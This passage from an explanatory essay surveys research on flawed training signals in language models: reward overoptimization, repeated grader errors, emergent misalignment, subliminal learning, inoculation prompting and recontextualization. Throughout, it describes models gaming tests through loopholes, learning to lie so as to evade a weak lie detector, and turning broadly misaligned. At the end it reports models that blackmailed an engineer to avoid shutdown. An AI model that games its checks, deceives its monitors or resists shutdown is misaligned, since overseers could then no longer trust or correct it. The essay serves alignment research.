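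Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their starting values. The constant α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's flaws undo the gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for instance, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. The score would return to its starting level at d = 5, but that would take about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

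Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall. If these errors were independent of the gold score and both followed bell curves, picking answers with higher proxy scores would always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score rose.

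Neither method needs a model that wants a high score, and best-of-n sampling doesn't even change the model's weights. So the results are a problem for both the chisel view and the three-step plan, since a flawed signal can produce a bad network without the network trying to exploit it. But every proxy that improved the gold score before the peak was useful despite its flaws. A developer who stops in time gets the benefit, but needs a better measure than the proxy to know when to stop, such as the gold model that Gao and colleagues had.

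Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize more than one with 1.2 billion. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is only weak evidence against the idea that more capable learners exploit a given flaw more, since Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and thought that neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

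In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, with no separate reward model. Quality rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak, quality often peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest of their three models, with 1 billion parameters, started to get worse almost immediately.

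The known remedies only partly work. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends scoring answers with several reward models instead of one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before. It also describes a result by Khalaf and colleagues that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods like best-of-n.

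More data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Across that range, 500 times as much data increases √(log M) by only about 40%. They also derived a rule that the KL divergence allowed during optimization should grow with log M, since a smaller divergence leaves some of the information in the data unused and a larger one risks over-optimization.

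### Mistakes that repeat

A grader that is wrong 5% of the time may do little harm or a great deal, depending on which answers it gets wrong. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that results differ across earlier studies of imperfect graders. In some, the model gamed its grader no more after training than before, while in others training made gaming much more common. Li and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether the grader repeats the same mistake across many problems.

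One test of this used a very small transformer that learned the products of the numbers from 2 to 9. There were 64 problems, and the model could answer each with any two-digit string. For each problem, the grader accepted the right answer and one wrong one, so its error rate was the same in every run. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others all 64 shared the same one, say "13".

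If the grader wrongly accepts "13" for just one problem, updates from that problem make "13" more likely, but updates from the other 63 make it less likely and usually outweigh them, because all the problems share the same weights. If the grader accepts "13" for every problem, all the updates make it more likely. Before training, about 13% of the answers the grader accepted were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all of them shared one. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own weights, the number of problems sharing the mistake no longer mattered.

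The average was 16%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With a learning rate three times as large, the share of wrong answers rose by an average of 60 percentage points when all the problems shared the same wrong answer. Two repairs to the grader that removed the same number of mistakes led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. This suggests that developers should first fix the mistakes that match a wrong answer the model already tends to give, which they can't identify from the error rate alone. The model had 101,706 weights, and the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

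### What flawed answers spread to

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that the damage can also spread far beyond the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The resulting model wrote insecure code. On questions unrelated to programming, it also told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

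Two control experiments helped identify the cause. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational in the prompt.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that it isn't specific to code. They wrote sets of 6,000 questions about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct answers didn't. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger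 effect than absurd ones.

Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with a reward. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and it became misaligned outside the subject it was trained on. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer, so they infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. A direction they found in GPT-4o's activations, which they call a "toxic persona", supports this. Pushing the original model along this direction made it misaligned, and pushing misaligned models the other way suppressed the behavior. Some of the reasoning models wrote about playing a "bad boy" character before they answered.

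On this account, a wrong answer in training is evidence about what kind of assistant would give it, and the update strengthens whatever makes the model behave like that kind of assistant. This would explain why the damage is so much broader than the mistake. It may also explain why the damage is easy to undo. Training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

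The size of the effect varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 13 sets of flawed data and compared each model's behavior before and after training. For eight kinds of bad behavior, they measured the increase as a fraction of the largest possible increase. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Matched training on good answers to the same questions produced almost no change. Ministral also lost some general ability, so part of its score may reflect confusion rather than misalignment. They trained each model only once on each dataset.

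In these models, insecure code was one of the weaker causes of misalignment. The average rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues made famous was 0.00. But the models became more discriminatory, by 0.18 on the same scale, which testing with only those questions would not have shown.

### Learning to game harmless tasks

Insecure code harms the user, which may be why it suggests a malicious assistant. *School of Reward Hacks*, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), examines what happens when the flawed answers are harmless. Each task has an obvious weakness in its grading. For example, a task might ask for a summary and mention that the grader counts certain keywords. The data pair an answer that exploits the weakness with a good-faith answer that serves as the control. Domingues and colleagues list training on such exploits among the kinds of training that have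 produced emergent misalignment.

A later experiment found much less of it. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports training a model to game tasks from this dataset, leaving out 100 coding tasks that had no good-faith answer. On 150 held-out tasks of the same kinds, the model's score for gaming rose by 44 points. But on 56 general questions, it gave misaligned answers only 0.8% to 1.4% of the time, up from 0.45% before training. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to game real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

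Gaming itself also spreads more easily in some models than in others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. After training on some of the loopholes, models in OpenAI's GPT-OSS family became significantly more likely to exploit the others. Qwen 3 models did so only if the prompt explicitly asked them to. Højmark and colleagues may have observed the same kind of difference when they found that learning to cheat made gpt-oss-120b much more responsive to its grader's wishes, but Kimi K2.5 only slightly more.

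All this makes a good case for accurate signals, but accuracy alone doesn't easily explain one of Betley and colleagues' controls. The educational condition changed only the apparent reason for writing the insecure code. The code was just as insecure and the model learned to produce it, but the model did not develop the misalignment.

### Training on honest answers only

If bad answers given for a good reason can be harmless, good answers given for a bad reason might do harm. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner tested this in 2025. They used coding problems like the one about the smallest of three numbers, in which the model can see the tests and one of them is wrong. The experiment had four steps:

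1. They gave the problems to GPT-4o-mini with an added instruction to pass the tests, even if this meant writing special cases for the incorrect ones. The model gamed the tests in 28% of its answers.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and removed any gamed answers that were left. Another language model judged which answers were gamed. Azarbal then searched the data by hand and found two or three that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
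3. They deleted the encouraging instruction from the prompts.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the result and tested it on new problems from the same source.

After training, the model gamed the tests significantly more often than before, although every program it had trained on was honest. Another copy, trained on honest answers with the encouraging instruction still in the prompts (the researchers call this standard training), gamed the tests less often than before training.

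The cause seems to be the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. In that reasoning, the model mentioned the tests in half of the training examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model noticed the faulty test for a function that finds the smallest of three numbers. It considered adding a condition to get around the test, but decided to start with the correct logic and wrote a function without the workaround. Most examples were less suspicious. In a random sample of ten, two were clearly suspicious, one was borderline and seven looked innocent.

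The labels were perfect judgments of the final program, but nobody had graded the reasoning. Fine-tuning still trained the model to write every token of each example, including "I could build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations". Because the instruction had been removed, the model learned to reason this way without being asked.

### Why gaming rose in one model and fell in another

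The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Gaming became more common in GPT-4o but less common in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had both gamed the tests often before this training. In every model, though, gaming was more common than after standard training on the same answers.

A commenter's suggestion about starting rates would explain this pattern. The examples teach a model both to think about passing the tests and to be honest after doing so. Suppose a model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its answers and games them in half of those, for an overall rate of 5%. If training raises the first figure to 50% and lowers the second to 30%, the overall rate triples to 15%. A model that starts out thinking about passing the tests in 90% of its answers, and also games them in half of those, has an overall rate of 45%. If training brings it to the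 same two figures, its rate falls to 15%. Standard training would make a model less likely to game the tests after thinking about passing them, without teaching either model to bring them up unprompted.

### Objections to the experiment

Turner regards the result as a success for the view that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it. A commenter objected that this combines two claims. The first is that training on written reasoning makes a model reason that way more often. The second is that training on an output strengthens the hidden computation that produced it. The experiment tests only the first claim, which is nearly certain to be true because the written reasoning is part of the output. The second is less certain, as the coin example showed. The commenter still thought it largely true, but it would need other evidence.

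The most useful missing comparison is a model trained on the honest programs without the reasoning. If gaming still increased, something in the programs themselves would have to be responsible. Otherwise, the written reasoning would account for the whole effect. Several readers asked for this test, and Azarbal agreed it would be valuable.

One of the headline results is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers reported that training on honest answers, with the instruction encouraging gaming removed from the prompts, produced nearly as much gaming as standard training on only gamed answers. But standard training keeps that instruction, so a model can learn from the gamed answers to cheat only when told to. The fairer comparison is training on gamed answers with the instruction also removed. This produced the most gaming of all, so the accuracy of the labels still made a difference.

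Other readers doubted that the idea was new, since work on goal misgeneralization had long held that a model can get high rewards for the wrong reasons and behave badly as a result. They were right about the earlier work, but this result differs from a case like CoinRun in two ways. The CoinRun agent went wrong when the coin moved, while GPT-4o-mini went wrong on problems just like those it had trained on. Running right also earned the agent its reward in training, whereas thinking about how to cheat didn't help GPT-4o-mini write honest programs. It picked up that habit only because the examples contained it. Another commenter seems right that many people would have predicted the result if they had been told about the experiment, and that Turner's view deserved credit mainly for suggesting it.

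The finding is also narrow, since it comes from a single set of coding problems and a multiple-choice version of the same set, where the researchers needed no judge to tell honest answers from gamed ones. Nobody has reported whether gaming would decline with longer training. The researchers say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models game tests today. Developers have little reason to encourage cheating while they collect answers and then remove that encouragement before training on them, though the opposite arrangement, known as recontextualization, is a proposed remedy.

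### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Honest programs could affect a model even without any suspicious reasoning, because a model's outputs can transmit its traits in ways no reader would notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In a version described in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher model receives an instruction that its favorite color is emerald, then writes sequences of numbers. A student model that trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction becomes more likely to name emerald as its favorite color.

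Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the two models having the same starting weights. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For some output, let g list how fast that output changes as each weight increases. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·δ, the sum of the products of the two lists. If the student trains to match the teacher's output with a squared-error loss, one update changes its weights by

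η(g·δ)g

and the part of this change that lies along δ is proportional to (g·δ)², which is never negative. So whatever the output is about, learning to match it can move the student toward the teacher's trait but never away from it. A student with different starting weights has a different g, and the argument no longer applies.

Researchers disagree about whether a shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, a large set of experiments on small language models, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared start isn't necessary but makes the effect far stronger. They gave teachers a preference for some animal and counted the runs in which the student's preference ended up stronger than in any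 control run. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs passed this test, and among those the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training text in a different order, 19% of runs passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

Tang and colleagues also found that the student learns partly from how often the teacher produces each number, which a filter that looks for mentions of animals would never catch. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

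The experiment with honest programs has almost the same design. The teacher is GPT-4o-mini with the encouraging instruction, and the student is GPT-4o-mini without it. Azarbal and colleagues reasoned that a purely subliminal effect would not transfer to other base models. But in all of those models, gaming was more common than after standard training, so they concluded that the visible reasoning must matter too. Tang and colleagues' results weaken this inference a little, because some subliminal transfer between different models is possible. But that transfer is usually slight, and the reasoning in these examples often discusses the tests openly, so it is still the more likely explanation in the other models. In GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest, both could contribute.

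## Changing the training prompt while keeping the reward

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner made a model cheat more often by deleting an instruction from its training prompts. In other experiments, adding an instruction made models cheat less often. The training answers and their scores stayed the same, so the prompts must have caused the difference between the trained models.

### Spanish in capital letters

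Suppose developers want a model to write in capital letters, but every answer in their training data is in both Spanish and capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model both habits. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) kept the model from picking up the Spanish habit by putting an instruction such as "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and leaving it out after training. They named this method inoculation prompting.

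Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and added an instruction to answer in Spanish. When they tested the model on unrelated requests, it almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals. In another experiment, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After training without an instruction, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half of the training data, the model reliably answered in French.

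In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at the same idea and tried it on four kinds of flawed training data. In one, every solution to a coding problem cheated by hard-coding the test shown in the problem. During training, they told the model that its code should work only on that test. With two of the four prompts they tried, Qwen 2 7B solved more problems correctly than before training, although it had trained only on cheats. It had probably learned from these examples both to follow instructions and to write proper code.

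In another experiment, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. On test reviews with the opposite pattern, the best training prompt restored most of the accuracy lost because of the misleading data. Irrelevant instructions, such as not to write code in C#, helped much less.

### What the prompt leaves to learn

Both teams explain the effect the same way. If a prompt already makes the model show a trait, training on examples of it changes the weights less. Wichers and colleagues write that the prompt removes the "optimization pressure" to internalize the behavior.

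An instruction in the training prompt can weaken the gradient's push toward a behavior by making that behavior more likely before the update. Suppose that before fine-tuning a model answers in Spanish with probability 0.01 and in capitals with probability 0.01, and treat each as a single choice. With the loss −ln *p*, the push toward a choice is 1 − *p*, so both pushes are 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish to 0.95, the push toward Spanish falls to 0.05, while the push toward capitals stays at 0.99.

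*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea in log-probabilities. It measures how much more likely the prompt makes an answer *y* to a request *x*:

A(x, y) = log π(y | x, inoculation prompt) − log π(y | x, neutral prompt)

Training then has to supply only what the prompt does not. In the example, Spanish has a loss of 4.605 under the neutral prompt. The instruction lowers this by ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.554, which leaves a loss of 0.051 for training to remove by changing the weights.

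If this is right, prompts that bring out the flaw more strongly before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.57 for cheating on code, 0.57 for agreeing with users' wrong answers to math problems, 0.69 for rude replies on Reddit and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. Tan and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They first trained a model to speak Spanish whenever its prompt read "You are Bob." That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention a language. A similar experiment with "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

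The explanation is incomplete, however. None of the prompts made the original Qwen 2 model cheat on code, presumably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, but some of them still protected it. Small changes in wording also matter more than one would expect from the explanation. In the math experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

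If a prompt asks for exactly what the answers contain, the loss can hardly fall and the model learns almost nothing, good or bad. Other prompts account for too little of the answers because the model refuses to comply. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful advice often failed to elicit it. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a wicked advisor.

### Recontextualization

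These experiments used fixed sets of answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own, so designers can also choose the prompt it sees while writing. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues use this freedom in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026). If they suspect that a reward favors lying, for example, each round of training has four steps:

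1. Generate. The model answers prompts that discourage lying, such as a request followed by "be honest to the user".
2. Score. The ordinary reward function scores the answers.
3. Swap. The program replaces the instruction with one that is more permissive, such as "lie to the user".
4. Update. The program changes the weights as if the model had written the same answers in response to the new prompts.

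In the policy-gradient formula, only the situation changes:

new θ = old θ + η R ∇log π(a | s′)

The policy chose the answer a in situation s, where the prompt asked for honesty. The update uses s′, where the prompt permits lying.

Suppose the model lies 80% of the time when the prompt tells it to. A reward for a lie then pushes it toward lying by only 0.2, because the prompt already makes lying likely. An equal reward for an honest answer pushes it toward honesty by 0.8, four times as much. And since the training prompt permits lying, the model never gets a reward for lying after being asked to be honest.

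The effect of changing the prompt depends on which prompt is more permissive. In one test, the researchers used tasks with gameable grading from *School of Reward Hacks*. They sampled 50 answers to each task from GPT-4.1-mini, kept the one that scored highest on the gameable measure and fine-tuned the model on it. When they used the same prompt for generating answers and training, gaming increased, whether the prompt was neutral, encouraged gaming or discouraged it. Gaming fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the one used to generate the answers.

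A coding experiment gave a similar result. One of the three tests that the model could see was always wrong, and the reward was the number of tests passed. Ordinary training raised the share of answers that gamed the tests to as much as 33%. The best version of recontextualization prompted the model for general solutions when it wrote its answers, then trained it on those answers with a prompt to pass the tests by any means. The resulting model gamed the tests in about 11% of its answers and solved more than 53% of the problems correctly.

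### A weak lie detector and a strong one

The team also tested recontextualization with a reward that favored undetected lies. The training data contained truthful and deceptive versions of an assistant's emails, and the team used a simple classifier to detect the lies from a model's activations. A truthful email got a score of 1, a lie the classifier caught got −1, and a lie it missed got 2. They trained a reward model to prefer emails with higher scores, then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO for about 300 steps.

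The weak detector caught 70% of the lies. By these scores, a lie earned an average reward of 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1, much less than a truthful answer earned. A model that could not tell which lies would escape detection should therefore have become more honest. Ordinary training instead raised the rate of deception by as much as 48.6 percentage points. This suggests another case of a grader repeating its mistakes, in which the missed lies had something in common that the reward model learned to favor and the language model learned to produce.

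Recontextualization prevented the increase. When the model wrote responses under an instruction to be honest and was then trained on those responses with no instruction, deception fell by 1.7 points. All three combinations of prompts the researchers tried also scored higher than ordinary training on a "true" reward, which was zero for any lie. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model could also prevent deception, but the model then improved less.

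Part of this benefit may be unrelated to honesty. Swapping the prompt moves many tokens' probabilities far from what they were when the model wrote the answer, so GRPO's clipping applies more often and slows training. Random instructions could therefore also help, although the meaning of the instructions still made a difference.

With a detector that caught 95% of the lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, compared with 6.0% for recontextualization. The difference between the two methods is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. But ordinary training also achieved a higher true reward, 1.90 compared with 1.71.

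Ordinary training increased deception with the weak detector but reduced it with the strong one. Developers who can get a better signal should use it, and recontextualization is most useful when they can't. It may also be worth using when they don't know how good their signal is, because it did much better than ordinary training with the weak detector and only slightly worse with the strong one.

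### A comparison with other remedies

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from December 2025, compares inoculation with other ways to prevent cheating. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that mentioned a function called `run_tests()`, which would check the answer. A loophole let the model define its own `run_tests()`, which the program would then use instead. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. During training, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run.

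They tried closing the loophole, penalizing answers that a detector flagged, and leaving flagged answers out of the updates ("screening"). They repeated each kind of training three times. The table gives the share of answers in which the model cheated after training, with the loophole open.

| Training | Answers that cheated |
|---|---|
| Loophole open, no remedy | 79% |
| Loophole closed | about 0% |
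| Penalty, perfect detector | about 0% |
| Screening, perfect detector | 0.9% |
| Penalty, detector wrong at random 10% of the time | 15% |
| Penalty, detector based on activations | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | ranged from low to nearly complete cheating |

Inoculation gave only modest protection, and the prompt that protected best also reduced the model's ability to solve problems the most. With the perfect detector, by contrast, both penalties and screening produced models that solved more problems than the one trained without a loophole. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) also reports partial protection in reinforcement learning on code. After inoculation, models cheated in 23% to 45% of their answers, depending on the test prompt, while a model trained without inoculation cheated in 49.8% when tested with its training prompt.

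A perfect detector is seldom available, and the good result with activations came from only three runs. In later experiments with ten runs per condition, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*) found that penalties from realistic detectors gave much less protection.

Inoculation may do worse here than on fixed examples because the model keeps practicing the cheat. Wichers and colleagues found preliminary evidence that longer training can weaken the method, perhaps because it overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. The benchmark also measured only whether models would cheat. Anthropic has reported a different benefit from inoculation in its own reinforcement learning, where it made cheating less likely to spread into broader misalignment. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes,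 2026) says that Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup, Claude Mythos Preview.

### Behavior tied to a cue

Inoculation may also appear to work because a model has learned to show a trait only when the training prompt is present. Any fixed prompt could have this effect, whatever its content. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) looked for this effect in seven experimental setups, most of them based on those of Tan, Wichers and their colleagues.

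In one setup, a model was trained on playful answers in French, with a fixed prompt that asked for playfulness. This suppressed the unwanted playfulness but also the French, which was meant to stay. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of different wordings restored most of the French and only a little of the playfulness. Varied wordings make it harder for the model to tie what it learns to one sentence. In most of the other setups, though, varying the wording also restored much of the unwanted trait.

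Irrelevant prompts sometimes worked as well. When the training data contained bad medical advice, a prompt that cast the model as a chess player made it less misaligned in general. But when the answers were in Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation has a real effect of its own when it works well, and that the share due to the fixed cue varies between setups. They ran each condition only once. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) supports their account by finding that inoculation protects better when training uses fewer distinct prompts.

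If a model has tied its bad behavior to a cue, the cue should bring the behavior back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a prompt can do this even if it resembles the cue only very loosely. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models trained on the same data gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 answers. Inoculation usually reduced this to almost nothing. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the rate was nearly 100%, and models also often gave the name when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Another inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, left far fewer prompts that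 triggered the behavior.

Betley and colleagues' control used insecure code for teaching and had seemed to prevent broad misalignment, but it turned out to have the same weakness. When the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment in 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers but only 0.3% of GPT-4o's.

The problem is smaller when models train on answers they wrote themselves, as they do in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions with a prompt that asked for them. The same prompt later produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the answers, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. With GPT-4.1's own answers, neither a harmless variant of the prompt nor the opposite instruction brought the behavior back. A similar experiment with Qwen3-32B showed no such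 improvement.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger. Prompts brought suppressed behavior back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The result is a correlation, so the internal state may not be the cause, and it comes from a single family of models.

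### Removing the cue

Africa and Holmes tried to make the cue impossible to type. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary, taught the model that it stood for the unwanted trait, used it as the inoculation prompt and deleted it after training. In an experiment using reckless advice about extreme sports, they compared this method with a recent variant of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. When they typed the English prompt, 32% of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training with the variant, compared with 0.1% after training with the new token.

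The method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and the researchers concluded that it hides the behavior rather than removing it. When they used a model's weights to search for a prompt that would bring the behavior back, they largely succeeded with Gemma, partly with OLMo, and not with Qwen. In *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, Gautam and Shah (2026) train the model further to make its behavior consistent across prompts, and report that this reduces the misalignment that the cue still triggers.

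A hidden behavior matters if users can trigger it by accident. A user who deliberately asks for reckless advice is responsible for what follows. But a teacher who mentions her class while asking about something else could get a misaligned answer she did nothing to invite, and developers who test the model only with ordinary questions would never see such an answer.

### Wanted behavior

A model can stop giving a bad answer without starting to give the correct one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that agree with users' wrong answers to problems about greatest common divisors. Inoculation prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement by an average of 20.9 percentage points, and one reduced it by 55.3. But in every condition, the models rejected the wrong answer and gave the right one less than 0.6% of the time. Instead, they refused, avoided committing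 to an answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's answer.

Recontextualization did better in an experiment on chat, where the reward combined the quality of an answer with its sycophancy. The trained models became less sycophantic than with ordinary training, and their answers were of about the same quality. The reward for quality may explain the better result, since a model that refused to answer would have lost that reward. However, the two experiments used different models and tasks, and a judge's rating of quality is a looser test than whether a sum is right.

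Inoculation can also suppress traits that developers want the model to learn. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that if every example carries the inoculation prompt, no example teaches the model to keep the wanted trait when the prompt is absent. They set aside 5% of the training examples that showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one, gave them varied ordinary prompts, and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. The remaining examples kept the inoculation prompt.

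Averaged over six combinations of traits, this preserved more of the wanted trait and produced less of the unwanted one than ordinary inoculation did. But it also brought back some of the need for accurate grading. When the researchers let flawed examples into the clean group, much more of the unwanted behavior appeared, while wrongly inoculating clean examples did little harm. Developers can therefore classify as clean only the examples they are sure of, which is much easier than grading every example correctly.

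A model might also learn to ignore instructions if its training answers don't match its prompts. With recontextualization, the prompt for every training answer may tell the model to lie, although most of the answers are honest. Azarbal and colleagues found that their models became somewhat worse at following instructions in general and less willing to misbehave on request. Developers may sometimes need a model to misbehave, for example to find out whether a coding task has a loophole. Wichers and colleagues found a decline in instruction following after inoculation on Reddit data but none on code. But inoculation made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when asked.

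### Where the designers' wishes enter

Developers who know the flaw well enough to write a prompt about it could try to correct the reward instead, but Azarbal and colleagues argue that this is often hard. Human raters like flattery, and there is no obvious way to collect ratings from people who don't. Regrading a large set of answers can be expensive, and programs graded by tests will always be rewarded for passing them.

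These are good practical reasons, but they don't show that designers can avoid specifying what they want. A designer who trains a model on Spanish answers in capitals might want it to learn only the Spanish or only the capitals. Tan and colleagues used the same answers to train one model that wrote English in capitals and another that wrote Spanish in ordinary letters. Nothing in the data or the loss favored either result. The prompt alone determined which one occurred, so the designers had moved part of the specification into the prompt.

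Writing such a prompt is much less demanding than specifying a reward, though. A reward function has to score every answer. Someone writing a prompt can name one kind of mistake in a few words and rely on the model's understanding of them, without identifying which answers contain the mistake or describing a good answer.

The training prompt can also describe the unwanted behavior loosely. In Azarbal and colleagues' tests on tasks that could be gamed, a general instruction to overfit to the grading criteria worked better than one that named the specific cheat for each task. Tan and colleagues found that the single prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment from training on insecure code, on gamed tasks, and even on answers that merely expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

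But a slight change in wording can make the prompt ineffective. Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the prompt that most strongly produces the unwanted behavior in the original model, which requires a way to measure that behavior. Developers also need to measure whether the training succeeded, and Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that they should test prompts resembling the cue as well as ordinary ones. As in the search for optimal rewards, designers can train on a signal that differs from their goal because they use the goal elsewhere, in this case to choose the prompt and check the result.

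This makes unknown flaws in the grader the hardest to handle. Developers who don't suspect that their grader rewards flattery have no reason to write a prompt about flattery or to test for it. A general prompt may still cover some cheats that nobody has thought of, as the result with gameable tasks suggests.

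## Choosing the data, the starting model and the weights that training changes

A developer who suspects a particular flaw in a training signal can write a prompt about it. Developers can also leave the signal and prompts unchanged and instead choose the situations a model trains on, the text it was trained on beforehand, or which weights an update may change.

### Training on cases like the test

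In 2025, Anthropic reported that in a fictional test, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude. Their tests give the model a goal that it could achieve by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on good behavior in situations nearly the same as the test. Claude generated a large number of these scenarios, and the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had resisted the temptation. The average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

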